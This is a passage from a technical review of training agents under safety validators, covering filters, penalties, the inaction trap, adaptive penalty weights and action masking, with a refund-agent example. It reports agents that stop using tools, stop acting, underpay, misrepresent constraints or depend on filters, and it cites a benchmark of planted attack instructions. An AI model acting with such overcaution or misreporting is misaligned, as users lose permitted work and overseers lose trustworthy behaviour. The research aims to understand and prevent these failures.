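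The drift can make an action more likely even though the validator rejected it. Suppose the policy proposes the unapproved payment 95 percent of the time and asks the supervisor 1 percent of the time. If the filter turns each forbidden payment into a request and training records the executed action, "ask" fills 96 percent of the records. If the supervisor then refuses and the attempt ends worse than the baseline, the update makes asking less likely. Since the probabilities must sum to one, most of the probability removed from asking goes to the most common alternative, the forbidden payment.

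The group-relative training used for language models is also on-policy, so the same warning applies to a language agent whose software edits its actions. Zhang and colleagues avoided this problem when training a humanoid robot. Their walking policy learns on-policy from the probabilities of its own proposals and the returns of the filtered runs, while the filter and the networks that train it learn off-policy from stored experience.

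The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) recommends the opposite for the critic, the network that estimates values. It argues that the critic should learn from the executed action, because otherwise it credits outcomes to actions that never took place. The disagreement is smaller than it looks, because a critic trained on proposals estimates what follows from proposing an action while the filter is on, whereas one trained on executed actions estimates what follows from carrying it out. Either is sound, as long as the critic trained on proposals isn't used to predict what an agent will achieve without its filter.

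### A benchmark with two balancing tasks

Krasowski and colleagues tested the records on two simulated tasks: holding a pendulum upright and keeping a quadrotor, a drone with four rotors, hovering in place. The quadrotor could move only in a vertical plane, and random disturbances pushed it. They used five learning algorithms and trained each configuration ten times. Three of the algorithms were off-policy: twin delayed deep deterministic policy gradient (TD3), soft actor-critic (SAC) and deep Q-network (DQN). The other two were versions of proximal policy optimization (PPO), an on-policy method, one with continuous actions and one with discrete actions.

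None of the filtered agents broke a constraint. On the quadrotor, three of the five unfiltered agents still violated constraints in 94 to 96 percent of steps after training. But unfiltered PPO with discrete actions ended with no violations and a reward as high as that of any filtered version.

The table gives the quadrotor results for random replacement. Rewards closer to zero are better. The percentage in brackets is the intervention rate, the share of steps in which the filter changed the action.

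| Algorithm | Proposed action | Proposed with penalty | Executed action | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO, continuous | −0.39 (23%) | −0.28 (10%) | −0.43 (86%) | −0.36 (41%) |
| PPO, discrete | −0.13 (2%) | −0.11 (0%) | −0.42 (82%) | −0.38 (32%) |
| TD3 | −0.19 (12%) | −0.21 (13%) | −0.18 (7%) | −0.21 (6%) |
| DQN | −0.05 (0%) | −0.06 (0%) | −0.07 (1%) | −0.07 (0%) |
| SAC | −0.15 (5%) | −0.15 (5%) | −0.15 (5%) | −0.16 (5%) |

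The first two rows show the on-policy problem. With the executed-action record, the filter still had to correct more than four in five of PPO's actions after training. The choice of record made little difference to the off-policy algorithms. The split was the same with projection, where recording the executed action helped all three off-policy algorithms a little and hurt both versions of PPO. The worst result was on the pendulum, supposedly the easier task, where continuous PPO with projection and executed-action records scored −1.14, while most other configurations scored between −0.06 and −0.15.

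Krasowski and colleagues ranked replacement first, ahead of projection and masking. On the quadrotor, with the plain proposed-action record, replacement averaged −0.18 with an average intervention rate of 8 percent, and projection averaged −0.24 with a rate of 37 percent. Masking's results ranged from −0.16 with TD3, the best of any method, to −0.43 with continuous PPO. Its intervention rate isn't comparable because it measures the size of the permitted set.

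They attribute projection's weakness partly to problems at the edge of the permitted set. A projected action often leaves the drone in a state with few permitted actions, and several rejections in a row can reduce the choice to almost nothing. Small numerical errors at the edge can also leave the projection without a solution, so the software still needs a failsafe.

The penalty gave the best average results for both methods, but it raised replacement's average only from −0.18 to −0.16, mostly through continuous PPO, and did not help SAC. It helped most clearly when projection was used with discrete PPO, where the reward rose from −0.34 to −0.24 and the intervention rate fell from 46 to 2 percent. Both tasks were small stabilisation tasks, so the ranking may not hold for others. The advice to keep executed actions out of on-policy training is better supported, since the theory and the results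 on both tasks agree with it.

### Agents that lean on the filter

A low intervention rate suggests that an agent has learned the rules, but removing the filter tests this more directly. *Safety Filtering While Training* (Pizarro Bejarano, Brunke and Schoellig, 2024) did this with a simulated drone that had to fly a figure of eight. The permitted area was 5 percent smaller than the figure, so following the path exactly would break a constraint.

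They made three changes to ordinary PPO training. A predictive filter corrected the actions during training, the agent paid a penalty proportional to the square of each correction, and every episode began in a state from which the filter could guarantee safety. Because PPO is on-policy, they recorded the proposed action. With all three changes, the agent violated constraints in about 0.2 percent of training steps, compared with 83 percent in ordinary training. (The figure isn't zero because they had softened the constraints so that the filter could always find a solution.)

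The next table compares the returns of the trained agents with and without the filter. The maximum is 250.

| Training | Return with filter | Return without filter |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, no penalty | 200.2 | 222.1 |
| Ordinary, best penalty for violations | 210.3 | 222.2 |
| Filtered, correction penalty weight 0.1 | 212.6 | 11.2 |
| Filtered, weight 1 | 214.1 | 31.2 |
| Filtered, weight 10 | 210.7 | 210.7 |
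| Filtered, weight 100 | 202.4 | 202.3 |

The agent with the best return under the filter was almost helpless without it. It had never seen in training what its own proposals would do, and the penalty was too weak to stop it from making bad ones. Raising the penalty weight to 10 lowered the return slightly but let the agent fly about as well without the filter as with it. The agent still broke constraints without the filter, though less often with larger penalties. Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues conclude that the filter should stay on, which is sensible for a drone that carries its filter everywhere. For the refund agent, good behaviour behind the validator is no evidence that it would ask for approval without the validator.

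Agents that trained with the filter and safe starts reached 80 percent of their final return in a tenth as many training steps as ordinary training. But with all three changes, each step took about five times as long because the filter had to solve a planning problem. On a real drone, the best filtered agent scored 316 out of 375, compared with 264 for an ordinary agent trained without a penalty for violations. That was only four points more than an ordinary agent trained with the penalty, which scored 312.

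### When many proposals lead to one result

Another weakness of projection is that it can hide how far a proposed action was from being acceptable. If the filter projects the refund agent's payments by amount, 101, 240 and 5,000 all become 100. With proposed-action records, all three then have the same outcome and reward, so the agent can't tell from these records that 101 was nearly acceptable and 5,000 was absurd.

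*Safe Reinforcement Learning using Action Projection* (2025) calls this action aliasing and compares two places to put the filter. In the first design, the filter is part of the environment, as in the refund example. In the second, it is the last layer of the policy, and training calculates how a small change in the proposed action would change the executed action. For many rejected proposals, the executed action would not change, so the gradient carries no information about them. Aliasing does more damage in the second design in both the theory and the experiments, though a penalty helps there too.

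*Koopman Control Barrier Filters in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) shows that learning can also stall under the first design. In one run with a cart balancing a pole, the filter mapped 55 percent of the action range to a single action. The critic's values varied by less than 0.001 across the range, compared with 1.14 in a healthy run, and learning stopped. A penalty that grew with the squared distance between the proposed and executed actions restored a gradient for the agent to follow. With that penalty and a critic trained on proposed actions, no runs stalled.

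To control a cart, the learner needs a penalty that shrinks as its proposed action gets closer to the nearest permitted one. On the refund claim, the same penalty would move the agent from 240 down to 100, teaching it to stop proposing forbidden payments but also to underpay the customer.

### A reason in words

After a rejection, a conventional learner receives at most a number. But a validator detects which rule failed, so it could give a language model a written explanation, such as "240 exceeds 100 and the record shows no approval; ask the supervisor first". The agent could then try again within the same attempt.

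*The Rise of Verbal Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a survey, distinguishes language that helps a model reason during a task from language used to update its weights. A rejection message used in a retry is the first kind. It enters the model's context, the text the model takes as input, but doesn't change its weights. Unless the software saves the message, the agent won't have that information when it starts the next claim.

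Shi, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Organizational Control Layer*, compared repairing rejected proposals with only blocking them. Language-model sellers negotiated with 50 synthetic buyers who tried, for instance, to extract private data or push the price below the seller's minimum. When fixed checks screened every proposal and only blocked the ones they rejected, sellers using the model Qwen-plus reached a deal without a violation in 60 percent of negotiations. Letting the system repair rejected proposals raised this to 94 percent and cut the average length from 8.5 rounds to 3.1. Putting the policy in the seller's prompt, with no checks, did not reduce violations, which occurred in 98 percent of those negotiations, compared with 94 percent without any control.

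In that experiment, however, the software repaired each rejected proposal by a fixed procedure, rather than having a language model read the reason and revise it. A price below the seller's minimum, for example, was raised to the minimum, which is a form of projection. To compare this with revision by a model, Shi and colleagues ran ToolGuard, a system that compiles company policies into checking code, and let the model revise each rejected proposal once. The model's revisions passed the check in 74 of 120 cases, and the fixed repairs passed in all 75. Yet the share of valid deals was similar, at 92 percent with the model's revisions and 88 percent with the fixed repairs, a difference well within chance.

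A message can't always give the full reason. In these negotiations, the rejection feedback withheld the buyer's price limit, because the seller wasn't supposed to know it. And a valid deal isn't necessarily a good one. In a separate test with GPT-5.4-mini, the control layer raised valid deals from 12 to 96 percent, while the seller's average reward fell from 27.0 to 18.4. (The higher figure includes deals that broke the rules.)

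### Keeping the lesson as a rule

Developers can turn rejections into stored rules, which carry lessons from one attempt to the next without training. *Aligning Progress and Feasibility* (Wen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes such a system for text-based household tasks, online shopping and a crafting game. A language model first attempted 50 practice tasks in each, and the system collected every action that the environment explicitly refused. The model then compared refused actions with successful ones, guessed the missing precondition, and wrote it as a short Python function. Each function returns a verdict, an error message and a suggested correction.

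The system then tested each candidate rule on all the recorded actions and discarded any rule that would have blocked a successful one. It repeatedly picked, from the remaining rules, the one that caught the largest number of refused actions not yet covered. During new tasks, the rules check each proposed action before it reaches the environment, and the agent revises the action until it passes or the agent runs out of tries.

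The full system also has a second memory that stores plans from successful attempts, so its overall gain doesn't show how much the rules contribute. Removing only the rules lowered success on 134 household tasks from 94.8 to 85.8 percent and raised the share of invalid actions from 11.8 to 26.3 percent.

Wen and colleagues also compared executable rules with the same kind of rules written into the prompt, on 50 of the tasks:

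| Form of the rules | Tasks completed | Invalid actions |
|---|---|---|
| No rules | 88% | 21.6% |
| In the prompt | 84% | 12.1% |
| Executable | 94% | 11.0% |
| Both | 92% | 4.7% |

Each task is worth 2 points, so the differences in success are small. Still, the agent with the fewest invalid actions didn't complete the most tasks, and putting the rules in the prompt nearly halved invalid actions without increasing success. Wen and colleagues suggest that rules in a prompt can make an agent overly conservative.

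The refund agent's two rules are written down, so it doesn't need to infer them. The method would help where a system refuses actions without giving a reason, such as a bank that returns a bare error for closed accounts. It can learn only from refusals. Any action the environment carries out counts as valid, even a useless one, so an underpayment would be counted as a good example. The test against false rejections covers only the recorded actions, so a rule could block an acceptable action that never came up in practice.

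The *Organizational Control Layer* also learns rules, but from the opposite kind of error, a violation that the existing checks let through and a language-model judge noticed afterwards. The system proposes a rule and replays a few test negotiations with and without it. It keeps the rule only if the rule catches something, leaves no executed violations in the test, and blocks no more safe steps than were blocked without it. A new rule can add to the hard constraints but never relax them.

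Three of the 26 candidate families of rules survived, all about privacy. With buyers the system hadn't seen, these three cut the share of adversarial negotiations with a violation from 57.0 to 31.1 percent and blocked no safe steps with ordinary buyers. Using a rule from every family cut that share slightly further, to 28.9 percent, but caused false rejections in 13.3 percent of negotiations with ordinary buyers.

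Shi and colleagues then gave the same three rules to a seller running on Claude, and violations fell from 52.8 to 25.0 percent. The rules carried over because they are part of the software around the model, so developers can replace the model and keep them. The rate of success without a violation or a blocked safe step rose by only 3 to 5 points, within the margin of error. The researchers deliberately gave the sellers weak instructions, so a normal seller would probably commit fewer violations even without the rules. The rules aren't strictly hard constraints, because a language model decides whether each one applies. At least a quarter of the adversarial negotiations still contained a violation.

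### From the message into the weights

Training can also build the content of a written rejection into the model's weights. Hübotter, Lübeck and colleagues (2026) do this in *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation* with messages such as the runtime errors of failed programs. After the model makes an attempt and receives feedback, the same model calculates the probability of each token in that attempt with the feedback in its context. Training then moves the model's probabilities without the feedback toward those it calculated with the feedback.

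On the blocked refund, the informed copy would still give a high probability to verifying the customer. Where the agent wrote "pay 240", it would give "ask the supervisor" a higher probability. Training would therefore mainly change the faulty step, which basic group-relative training can't do. Hübotter and colleagues report that the method beats reinforcement learning from scores alone, even where the environment returns only a score. In that case, it uses successful attempts as feedback for failed ones.

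*Learning from Language Feedback via Variational Policy Distillation* (2026) points out that written feedback matters most when every attempt at a task fails, because score-based training then halts but a written message still carries information. It also identifies a weakness in this approach, which is that the informed copy isn't trained as a teacher and relies on the model's existing ability to interpret the feedback.

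The wording of the message therefore matters more in self-distillation than in a retry. If the validator returns only "amount exceeds 100", an informed copy may conclude that the agent should have paid 100. In a retry, that mistake costs one customer 140. In self-distillation, training teaches the policy to repeat it, and the validator will accept the payment every time.

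## Penalties for rejected actions, and how they can teach inaction

The simplest way to train on rejections is to subtract a fixed amount L from the reward for each one, which requires no written explanation. But L is hard to choose, and the right value depends on whether the forbidden action was executed.

### What the penalty has to outweigh

For example, suppose a company owes a verified customer 240. The agent gets a reward of 1 for paying in full, the discount factor is 0.9, and the supervisor approves 80 percent of requests. The expected discounted reward for asking first and paying at the next step is therefore 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72.

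Under a blocking validator that ends the attempt, paying without approval earns 0. Asking is already the better choice, and a penalty only widens the gap from 0.72 to 0.72 + L. The agent may learn faster, but with enough training it would learn to ask anyway. (The exception is software that asks the supervisor on the agent's behalf, where only the penalty makes asking the better choice.)

Under a scoring validator, the payment goes through and the agent earns 1 − L, so the penalty L must exceed 0.28 for asking the supervisor to be the better choice. If the agent can tell that the supervisor will refuse, asking earns nothing and L must exceed 1. If the validator catches only half of the forbidden payments, the penalty must be twice as large, and no penalty deters instalments that the validator never detects.

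Even a penalty large enough to teach an agent to avoid violations doesn't prevent the ones it commits while learning. *Learning When to Act* (Haroon, Rodríguez-Seda and colleagues, 2026) compared two arrangements on a simulated pendulum, a cart with a pole, and a quadrotor. The agent chose both a control command and how long to wait before the next one, and the aim was to wait as long as was safe. In the first arrangement, a backup controller overrode unsafe choices, and the agent lost 100 points for each override. In the second, the agent was only penalized for breaking the same safety condition, with no override. The second agent had hard-violation rates of up to 35 percent at its best point in training, and its waiting times were 21 to 52 percent shorter than the first agent's.

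A penalty can still do harm when a validator blocks rejected actions. When Haroon and colleagues trained an agent on the pendulum with PPO, an on-policy algorithm, it either defaulted to the shortest possible wait or kept triggering the override, whatever the reward settings. They suggest that large, rare penalties suit off-policy algorithms better, because these algorithms can replay the few episodes with penalties.

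### The inaction trap

Now let the agent carry on after a rejection. Say it completes a claim with probability p, collects k rejections on the way on average, and loses L for each. A completed claim earns 1 and stopping at once earns 0. Ignoring the discount, trying is worth p − Lk, so trying beats stopping only if

p > L × k, or L < p ÷ k

Early in training, the agent might succeed on 5 percent of claims and collect three rejections per claim. The penalty per rejection, L, must then be below 0.05 ÷ 3, or about 0.017, for trying to be better than doing nothing. Later, with a success rate of 80 percent and 0.2 rejections per claim, L only has to be below 4. With a penalty of 0.2, the expected return from trying is −0.55 at the early stage and 0.76 at the later one.

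The same penalty can therefore make a beginner stop trying and barely affect a competent agent, so it should start small or start late. Delaying the penalty is safe under a blocking validator, because no forbidden payment goes out in the meantime. It is not safe under a scoring validator, whose penalty has to exceed 0.28 to make the violation unprofitable. Since the penalty also has to stay below 0.017 to keep the beginner trying, it cannot meet both requirements. The designers would have to block the payments, or bring the agent to a reasonable standard by other means before penalising it.

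The inequality compares stopping only with what the agent does now. Verifying, asking and then paying earns more than either and incurs no penalties, but it takes several correct steps in the right order. The agent can stop in one step and will quite often do so by chance. Underpaying, which also earns 0 and incurs no penalty, is nearly as easy to find. Once the agent always stops or underpays, it is caught in the inaction trap, because it no longer sees a success that could teach it to do otherwise.

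A penalty for stopping would raise the beginner's limit on L, but it would also push the agent towards paying impostors, because stopping is the right response to them. With a penalty of 0.5, the limit rises from 0.017 to (0.05 + 0.5) ÷ 3, or about 0.18. Yin and colleagues met a related problem when they trained their safety filter. An episode ended early if a violation became too severe, which let the filter escape a long run of smaller penalties. They added a bonus for every step survived and a penalty for early termination. The bonus suits the task of keeping a pole upright on a cart, but it would teach a refund agent to stall.

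### Four failures and two penalties

When all four attempts at a claim fail, group-relative training has nothing to compare. A penalty of 0.2 on two of them changes this:

| Attempt | Reward without penalty | Reward with penalty | Advantage with penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stop at once | 0 | 0 | +1 |
| Verify, pay 100, stop | 0 | 0 | +1 |
| Verify, propose 240 (rejected) | 0 | −0.2 | −1 |
| Propose 240 (rejected) | 0 | −0.2 | −1 |

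The agent now learns to avoid unapproved payments, but also to stop at once and to underpay.

A smaller penalty would not help here, because the formula divides by the group's standard deviation. Even a penalty of 0.001 produces the same advantages of +1 and −1. The limit of 0.017 protects a beginner only when training uses unscaled rewards or the group contains a success. With a success rate of 5 percent, 81 percent of groups of four contain no success. For groups of 64, the size used for *DeepSeekMath*, the share falls to about 4 percent, so larger groups offer some protection.

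The attempts must also differ in their penalties. *Training LLMs for Multi-Agent Collaboration with Verifiable Information Rewards* (2026) describes agents that request information from one another. Each turn of speech carries a fixed penalty of 0.05. Every attempt in a group receives it, so it cancels out and has no effect on training. The further penalty of 0.10 for an invalid request does affect training, because only some attempts make one.

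Li and Shi (2026), in *RLVP*, put this in a formula. Let O be the reward for the outcome, P a score for keeping the rules, and β the weight on that score. The total reward is R = O + βP, and its variance within a group is

Var(R) = Var(O) + β² Var(P) + 2β Cov(O, P)

When every attempt fails, O is constant, so its variance and the covariance are both zero, leaving only β² Var(P). In the table, P is 0 for two attempts and −1 for the other two, which gives 0.2² × 0.25 = 0.01, the square of the standard deviation of 0.1. The same applies when every attempt succeeds, and only the penalty then separates clean successes from those that broke a rule.

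The covariance term matters when breaking a rule is profitable. Under a scoring validator, if two attempts pay without approval and succeed while two ask and are refused, the variance is 0.25 × (1 − β)². If β is below 1, the forbidden payments still get an advantage of +1. At exactly 1 the group provides no learning signal, and above 1 the signs reverse. This restates the earlier condition that the penalty must outweigh the gain.

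On a chain of file-handling tasks, Li and Shi counted how often training stalled because every attempt in a group failed with the same reward. With the outcome reward alone, this happened in 65 percent of iterations. Discarding such groups and sampling new ones lowered the figure only to 54 percent and required 5.6 times as many episodes. Adding rewards and penalties for individual actions lowered it to 8 percent without extra sampling.

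### Separate rewards for the task and the rules

RLVP, published in July 2026, is the most direct attempt to train language agents on a validator's rejections without teaching them inaction. It keeps the ordinary outcome reward and adds a second signal from a deterministic rule engine, which checks the state and the proposed action at each step. The agent receives a penalty for a violation and a credit for an action that meets an outstanding requirement, such as an identity check before a payment. Penalties and credits apply to the text of the responsible action, not to the whole attempt. The refund agent would therefore earn credit for verifying the customer and lose reward only for the words that proposed the unapproved payment.

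The trainers normalise the two channels separately before adding them, so that neither dominates the sum. They also start training with a few scripted demonstrations of compliant behaviour. Once the agent reliably follows the rules, they phase out the second channel.

The demonstrations are included because a credit can reinforce only what the agent already tries. Li and Shi show this with a task in which an agent must read an access file and request permission before writing to a protected file. If it skips either step, the system reports success but writes nothing. No method based on reward alone learned the task, because the agent never read the access file. After one scripted demonstration, the agent succeeded on every new instance. Reward alone would likewise fail to teach a refund agent to ask the supervisor if it never tried doing so.

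The first tests of the full recipe used made-up system-administration and customer-service tasks, with rules such as checking a precondition before acting and not repeating a request that was just refused. Agents trained only on outcomes solved the tasks but broke rules in nearly every episode. The full recipe cut violations to near zero and kept success high for models with 1.7 to 8 billion parameters. Without the credit and the demonstrations, the penalty did not reliably produce agents that were both successful and compliant. Removing only the credit made learning slower and less stable.

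The more realistic test used TerminalBench, a benchmark in which an agent runs real shell commands inside a container. The penalty applied to destructive commands, such as those that delete whole directories or drop a database. The table gives averages over five training runs of a 4-billion-parameter model.

| | Outcome reward and penalty | Outcome reward only |
|---|---|---|
| Violations per episode | 0.66 | 3.71 |
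| Task success | 0.097 | 0.122 |
| Productive actions per episode | about 13 | about 4 |

Violations fell to less than a fifth. The agent took three times as many productive actions, so it hadn't become passive. The difference in success rate is well within the variation between runs. But the success rate of an agent that fails nine tasks in ten can't fall much, so the result can't show that the penalty is harmless to a capable agent.

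In a separate experiment, Li and Shi trained a 30-billion-parameter model to prove theorems in the proof language Lean, using no reward signal except a penalty for each step that Lean rejected. Success fell to essentially zero in all three runs, because a model that attempts nothing is never penalized. Adding a credit for progress prevented this collapse in only one of three runs. No run collapsed under any of the three kinds of reward that had no penalty.

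Customer service tasks are closer to the refund agent's case, and they also show the risk of inaction. On airline tasks from τ-bench, a benchmark in which an agent serves a simulated customer under a written policy, training with generic rules such as "confirm before calling" made the agent stop acting within a few iterations. The safest way to follow that rule was to make no risky calls. Rules taken from the airline's own policy and phased out early avoided this collapse, but on average they did no better than the outcome reward alone. Those rules could be used to check whether a booking change was permitted, but not whether it was the one the customer wanted.

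False rejections may have a large effect even when they are few. In another customer-service test, a copy of the model replaced the rule engine as the source of penalties. It caught every violation, but about 6 percent of its rejections were false. Agents trained on its verdicts never completed a task and still averaged 0.94 violations per episode, compared with 0.38 under the exact rules. Li and Shi attribute this to the false rejections, because a frozen copy gave equally bad results. Training under the exact rules was not dependable here either. Its success rate was 0.33 with a standard deviation of 0.47, which is what one fully successful run and two complete failures would give.

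The results also call for caution because most of the evidence comes from proxy tasks, not from the live phone calls that motivated the work. Li works at Pine AI, which sells an assistant for making such calls, and so has an interest in the result. The chart of success and compliance on the proxy tasks lists three runs per setting in its title but five in its caption. These problems don't affect the variance argument, which is simple algebra, but how much a capable agent would benefit remains an open question.

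### Agents that stopped using their tools

*Policy-Verified Self-Training* (Yu, 2026) provides the clearest case of inaction in a language agent trained on a validator's rejections. The agents worked on AgentDojo, a set of banking, travel and office tasks in which some documents contain planted instructions, for example to send money to an attacker. A validator compiled from a written policy checked every tool call and blocked those that broke the policy. Yu trained the agents on pairs of attempts at the same task, making the better attempt more likely relative to the worse one, rather than applying a numerical penalty. The better attempt succeeded without a violation, while the worse one contained a rejected call. Yu cut the worse attempt off just after that call so that training would target it.

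On new tasks with the validator switched off, the share of runs with a violation fell from 37.2 to 10.3 percent, and successful attacks fell from 12.4 to 0.5 percent. A control agent, trained on failures that broke no rule, still had violations in 31.9 percent of its runs, so the first agent had learned something from the rejections themselves. Overall task success rose slightly, from 35.5 to 39.9 percent.

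The agent avoided some actions, though the average did not show it. In one training run, permitted uses of the money-transfer tool fell from 24.4 to 2.2 per 100 runs. The agent stopped creating calendar events in the travel tasks, and its success rate on travel tasks that required changing a record fell from 64.3 percent to zero.

Yu traces this to the examples. The pool of safe attempts contained no permitted transfer, so it was equally consistent with "never send money to a stranger" and "never send money". The validator's errors also contributed. In 26 of the 71 successful training attempts that it marked as violations, it had rejected a change the user had asked for. Replaying the untrained agent's attempts through the validator would reveal such false rejections before they affect training. Adding permitted examples helps but may not be enough, since the agent stopped using the calendar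 tool even though the pool contained 25 legitimate uses of it. The agent did learn to distinguish between forbidden and permitted payments and emails, since in matched tests it stopped taking the forbidden actions and still took some of the permitted ones.

In a second benchmark, of airline customer service, the same kind of training produced an agent that made no changes to any booking in 60 simulations. It still passed 31.7 percent of them, presumably because leaving the database alone was sometimes correct. The original model, which made about three changes per simulation, had passed 21.7 percent. Anyone who looked only at the success rate and the violation count would have mistaken the inaction for an improvement, but Yu noticed it by counting the changes.

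Rules that require an action are harder to satisfy by doing nothing. In *AgentLTL*, Elkoussy and Perez (2026) trained a 4-billion-parameter model with a reward based half on a score for following a procedure, including rules about which tools to call, in what order and how often. The other half depended on the answer and on similarity to a reference solution. On a benchmark of 360 tasks, correct answers rose from 13.4 to 57.2 percent and the average compliance score from 0.56 to 0.78. The tools did only simple arithmetic, and in most of these tasks the right procedure leads to the right answer, so the two halves of the reward usually favored the same behavior. The refund agent's two rules are prohibitions, so an agent that never pays anyone follows both. Elkoussy and Perez found the same weakness in one of their own rules, which requires every name in an answer to appear in a tool's output.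 A refusal to answer satisfies this rule because it contains no names.

Rewarding only the outcome has drawbacks too. In *Beyond Static Evaluation* (2026), Arora, Nigam and colleagues at Uber examined training for a customer-support agent. With only an outcome reward, the agent misrepresented a constraint in about 40 percent of the episodes that earned a positive reward. They added checks on the final records, penalties for prohibited calls, and a score that falls if the agent calls required tools too rarely or too often. That score directly penalizes inaction, though they don't report how much it helped.

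### Penalty weights that adjust themselves

The right penalty changes as the agent improves, so many researchers let training adjust it. They set a budget d for violations per episode and replace L with a weight λ, called a Lagrange multiplier. After each batch of episodes, with J the average number of violations in the batch, the weight changes as follows:

λ ← max(0, λ + η × (J − d))

The step size η sets how fast the weight λ changes. With a budget of 0.1 and η at 0.5, an average of 0.3 violations raises λ by 0.1, and an average of 0.04 lowers it by 0.03. *CSPO* (2026) describes the weight as an accumulation of past violations. *SafeDojo* (2026), a paper on training models that control robots, prefers this method to a fixed penalty, whose results depend heavily on the value chosen.

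A hard constraint has a budget of zero, and there the method breaks down. J can't be negative, so λ never falls. An unfiltered agent that picks actions by probability also keeps a small chance of every forbidden one, so violations keep occurring and λ keeps rising. In the refund example a weight just above 1 would make any forbidden payment unprofitable, but nothing in the update stops it there. *Provably Efficient Primal-Dual Reinforcement Learning for CMDPs with Non-stationary Objectives and Constraints* (2022) gives an upper limit for the ideal weight:

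ideal λ ≤ (reward of the best policy within budget − reward of a safer policy) ÷ slack

The slack is how far the safer policy stays below the budget. No policy can stay strictly below a budget of zero, so the slack is zero and the formula gives no limit on the weight. If no policy can even meet the budget, the weight tends to infinity, as *Constrained Variational Policy Optimization for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2022) notes.

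A rising penalty weight leads to inaction. The beginner agent with three rejections per claim stops trying if the penalty exceeds 0.017. With a zero budget, even a step size of 0.01 makes the first update set the weight λ to 0.03, already above that threshold.

False rejections can make a budget impossible to meet. In *Safety as a Budget*, Han (2026) trained a model that reads images and text with two budgets: it could help with at most 10 percent of harmful requests and refuse at most 10 percent of harmless ones. The second budget limits needless refusals, a chatbot's form of inaction. The model that scored the responses overstated the refusal rate by 16 percentage points. The true rate was about 2 percent, well within budget, but the penalty weight on refusals rose in every run and discouraged the trained model from refusing even harmful requests. Correcting the scores fixed the problem.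 If a validator wrongly rejected 16 percent of the refund agent's acceptable payments, the agent could meet a 10 percent budget only by proposing fewer payments.

Han also found that standard group-relative training cancels the weight, for the same reason it cancels the size of a fixed penalty. On a harmful request, an attempt's reward was 1 − (1 + λ) × harm. Dividing by the group's standard deviation removes the factor 1 + λ, so the weight climbed above 3 without reducing harm.

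Girgis, de Schaetzen and colleagues (2026), in *Constrained Group Relative Policy Optimization*, avoid this by normalising the reward and the violations separately and applying the weight afterwards:

advantage = normalised reward − λ × normalised violations

(Their version also scales the weights so that they sum to 1.) With this change and corrected scores, Han's model gave harmful help in 4.8 percent of test cases, compared with 8.9 percent after standard training. It refused at most 2 percent of 400 harmless requests.

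In a driving benchmark, Girgis and colleagues also tried to impose hard constraints by setting the reward to zero after any serious violation. The combined score for safety and progress was 0.651 before this training and fell to 0.612 after it. With adjustable weights and a budget of 1 percent per rule, the score rose to 0.774. The weights worked better because an attempt that broke one rule could still earn credit for following the others. But they did not turn the rules into hard constraints, since the car still left the drivable area in about 7 percent of scenes.

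### Extra rewards that leave the best policy unchanged

There is one family of extra rewards that can't make inaction the best policy if it wasn't already. In potential-based shaping, designers give each state s a number Φ(s), its potential, and add to every step the reward

F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

where s′ is the next state. As *Action-Dependent Optimality-Preserving Reward Shaping* (2025) recounts, Ng, Harada and Russell proved in 1999 that such rewards leave the set of best policies unchanged. The reason is that each potential is added at one step and subtracted at the next. If the potential is zero at the end of an episode, the discounted extra rewards always sum to −Φ(s₀), where s₀ is the first state.

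For the refund agent, the potential might be 0 at the start, 0.5 after verification, 0.8 after approval and 0 at the end. With γ at 0.9, verifying adds 0.45, obtaining approval adds 0.22, and ending the episode subtracts 0.8. The discounted total is 0.45 + 0.198 − 0.648 = 0. An agent that obtains approval and then stops without paying the refund also gets a total of 0. A flat credit of 0.2 for each compliant step, never taken back, would give that agent 0.4 before discounting, even though it never paid the refund. RLVP's credits are flat, which is one reason to phase them out.

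A rejection penalty generally isn't potential-based. It subtracts 3L from an attempt with three rejections and nothing from an attempt with none, so two attempts at the same claim can have different totals. No choice of potential can reproduce this penalty. A blocked payment and rereading the record can both leave the claim exactly as it was, so the potential doesn't change in either case. Both actions would therefore have to earn the same extra reward, but the penalty subtracts L only for the blocked payment.

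Not every penalty changes the best policy, though. According to *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2026), the potential-based form is necessary only to guarantee that the best policy stays the same in every environment, whatever its rewards. Under a blocking validator, if the best policy never triggers a rejection, a penalty doesn't lower its return, so it stays the best. The agent in the inaction trap has then failed to find that policy. But a penalty can change the best policy when the agent can't succeed without risking a rejection. If a bank refuses nine transfers in ten for reasons the agent can't check, trying is worth 0.1 − 0.9L, and any penalty L above about 0.11 makes inaction the best policy, however long the agent trains.

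Group-relative training limits what shaping can do about this. All attempts in a group start from the same claim, so potential-based rewards add the same amount to each attempt's total and cancel when attempts are compared, as does the fixed penalty for each turn of speech. An extra reward can affect training on whole attempts only if its total differs between attempts, and then the 1999 guarantee no longer covers it. Shaping is still useful when trainers score each step separately. It lowers the value of every action in a state by the same Φ(s), as a baseline does. A good choice of potential can therefore speed up learning without changing which action is best.

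## Masking forbidden actions, and what the agent knows without the mask

Masking prevents an agent from proposing a forbidden action, whereas a penalty can teach the agent only after it has proposed one. At every step, the software runs the validator on each available action and removes the ones that fail, and the agent chooses from the rest. If the refund agent has verified a customer but has no approval, it can pay 100, ask the supervisor or stop, but it can't pay 240.

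Masking enforces a hard constraint from the first step of training, as a blocking validator does. The agent wastes no attempts on forbidden actions, but it also gets no rejections to learn from. If someone later switches the mask off, the agent can choose forbidden actions that it has never had to avoid.

### The gradient with and without a mask

A policy network first gives each action a score, called a logit. The softmax function then turns the logits into probabilities:

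π(a | s) = exp(logit of a) ÷ sum of exp(logit) over all actions

In *A Closer Look at Invalid Action Masking in Policy Gradient Algorithms*, Huang and Ontañón (2020) work through an example with four actions, a₀ to a₃, whose logits are all 1. The agent picks a₀ and gets a return of 1. They calculate how training would change each logit, once with all actions available and once with a₂ forbidden. To mask a₂, they replace its logit with a large negative number, such as −100,000,000, before applying the softmax.

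| | a₀ (chosen) | a₁ | a₂ (forbidden) | a₃ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability without mask | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Gradient without mask | +0.75 | −0.25 | −0.25 | −0.25 |
| Probability with mask | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0 | 0.33 |
| Gradient with mask | +0.67 | −0.33 | 0 | −0.33 |

Without the mask, training lowers the logit of a₂ along with those of every other action the agent didn't choose. The mask sets the probability of a₂ to zero, so the gradient for its logit is also zero and training doesn't change it.

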